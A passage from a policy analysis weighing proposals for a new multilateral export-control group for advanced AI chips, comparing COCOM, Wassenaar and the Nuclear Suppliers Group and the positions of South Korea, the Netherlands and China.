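*Hard Then, Harder Now* advises Washington not to revive COCOM. Most advanced economies now depend on both the United States and China, and joining a formal body would make them choose, or appear to choose, between the two. Several governments hesitated to take sides even in 1949, when the Soviet threat was greater and they had far less trade to lose. Lind and Mastanduno think South Korea might decline an invitation. The United States would then have to either tolerate a major supplier outside the group or threaten it with sanctions.

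South Korea has reason to be cautious. China has reportedly warned it that companies could lose their supply of Chinese rare earths if they use them in equipment for US military contractors. If South Korea joined a group that restricts China by name, Beijing would have another reason to make such threats.

Lind and Mastanduno also expect a formal group to encourage Washington to use controls for purposes other than security. This worry is reasonable given Wolf and Weinstein's long list of purposes. Wolf and Weinstein insist the group would not serve protectionist ends, but they admit it will be hard to tell when a control on commercial goods has become a trade policy. Governments that agree on Chinese weapons may disagree about supply chains, and each added purpose gives another member a reason to refuse.

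The best counterargument is that some kind of control will come anyway. Wolf and Weinstein wrote in 2022 that Congress and the public would keep pressing for action, and that Washington would act alone if there were no common body. Washington issued its October 2022 rules five months later. The MATCH Act would also force the Netherlands to choose between its Chinese customers and its American suppliers, without giving it a vote on the list. A formal group might therefore make that choice more visible while letting smaller suppliers influence the options.

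But this argument holds only if membership restrains Washington. Wolf and Weinstein would exempt member countries' exports from most, but not all, US extraterritorial rules, and their group could not stop Congress from passing a new law. South Korea could join, suffer diplomatic damage as a result, and still face American demands the following year.

Events since 2022 partly support each side. As Wolf and Weinstein predicted, governments have changed their laws and adopted technology controls that Russia had blocked. But their lists name no country, and none of the proposed new bodies has gained much support, according to SIPRI. This fits Lind and Mastanduno's view that partners prefer to restrict sales without announcing an alliance against China.

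Other proposals face the same objection to different degrees. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* calls for a US-led "new COCOM" with effective enforcement. COCOM had no power to punish a member, so governments would have to commit to more than they did under the original, even though they now trade far more with the target. In a 2024 article for *Defense News* that Lind and Mastanduno cite, Andrei Brunel called for a treaty on semiconductor exports. A treaty would be harder for a new government to abandon, but many parliaments would first have to debate it in public, which COCOM's members avoided.

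A more modest idea is to continue the existing group without Russia. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and European officials discussed this in January 2024 under the name "Wassenaar minus one". Russia would have to agree to its own expulsion, so the others would probably have to meet separately. They could keep the promise not to target any state, which would make it easier for South Korea to take part. India might find it harder, because it buys Russian weapons and would have to take a position on Russia. Each government would still decide what to license to China, so the change would repair the list without producing a common chip policy.

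### An embargo or a non-proliferation group

The NSG included the Soviet Union from the start, despite the Cold War. Both superpowers already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep other countries from acquiring them. The Soviet Union could help write the group's rules without limiting its own arsenal, because the rules denied it nothing it needed.

The main purpose of a chip suppliers' group of the kind now under discussion would be to keep China from catching up in a technology the group's members already have. If China joined under a consensus rule, it could veto every control aimed at itself, so the group would have to exclude it, as COCOM excluded the Soviet Union.

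SIPRI notes that export controls traditionally apply to all buyers, whereas sanctions single out one state. The US chip controls single out China, but unlike with most sanctions, Washington aims to deny China a capability regardless of its behavior, so "embargo" is probably the most accurate word for them. A country outside the NPT can buy reactors from NSG members if it accepts full-scope safeguards, but Washington has set no comparable condition that would give China normal access to the best AI chips and machines.

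An embargo can be justified if the danger is serious enough. Wolf and Weinstein also deny that their proposed group would concern only China and Russia. It could, for example, control sales of surveillance equipment to any government that abuses human rights. But calling a group a non-proliferation body when it mainly restrains one rival could damage the groups that do apply general rules. Brockmann and Héau note that China and several developing countries already tell the United Nations that supplier groups unduly restrict peaceful trade.

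China is also becoming a supplier. If its companies eventually export large numbers of advanced AI processors or chipmaking machines, members of a group without China could refuse a dangerous buyer in a third country, and the buyer could go to a Chinese company instead. Suppliers had the same problem with France in the early 1970s, and the United States responded by bringing France into the NSG.

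SIPRI suggests that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement reconsider China's application, which stalled over doubts about its proliferation record. Membership might bring China's export controls closer to international practice, but it would add another veto to a group that already struggles with Russia's. It would also do little for the American aim of slowing China's chip industry, and a group formed for that purpose could not admit China. A group meant to keep AI chips from terrorists or particular third countries, however, would need China as a member.
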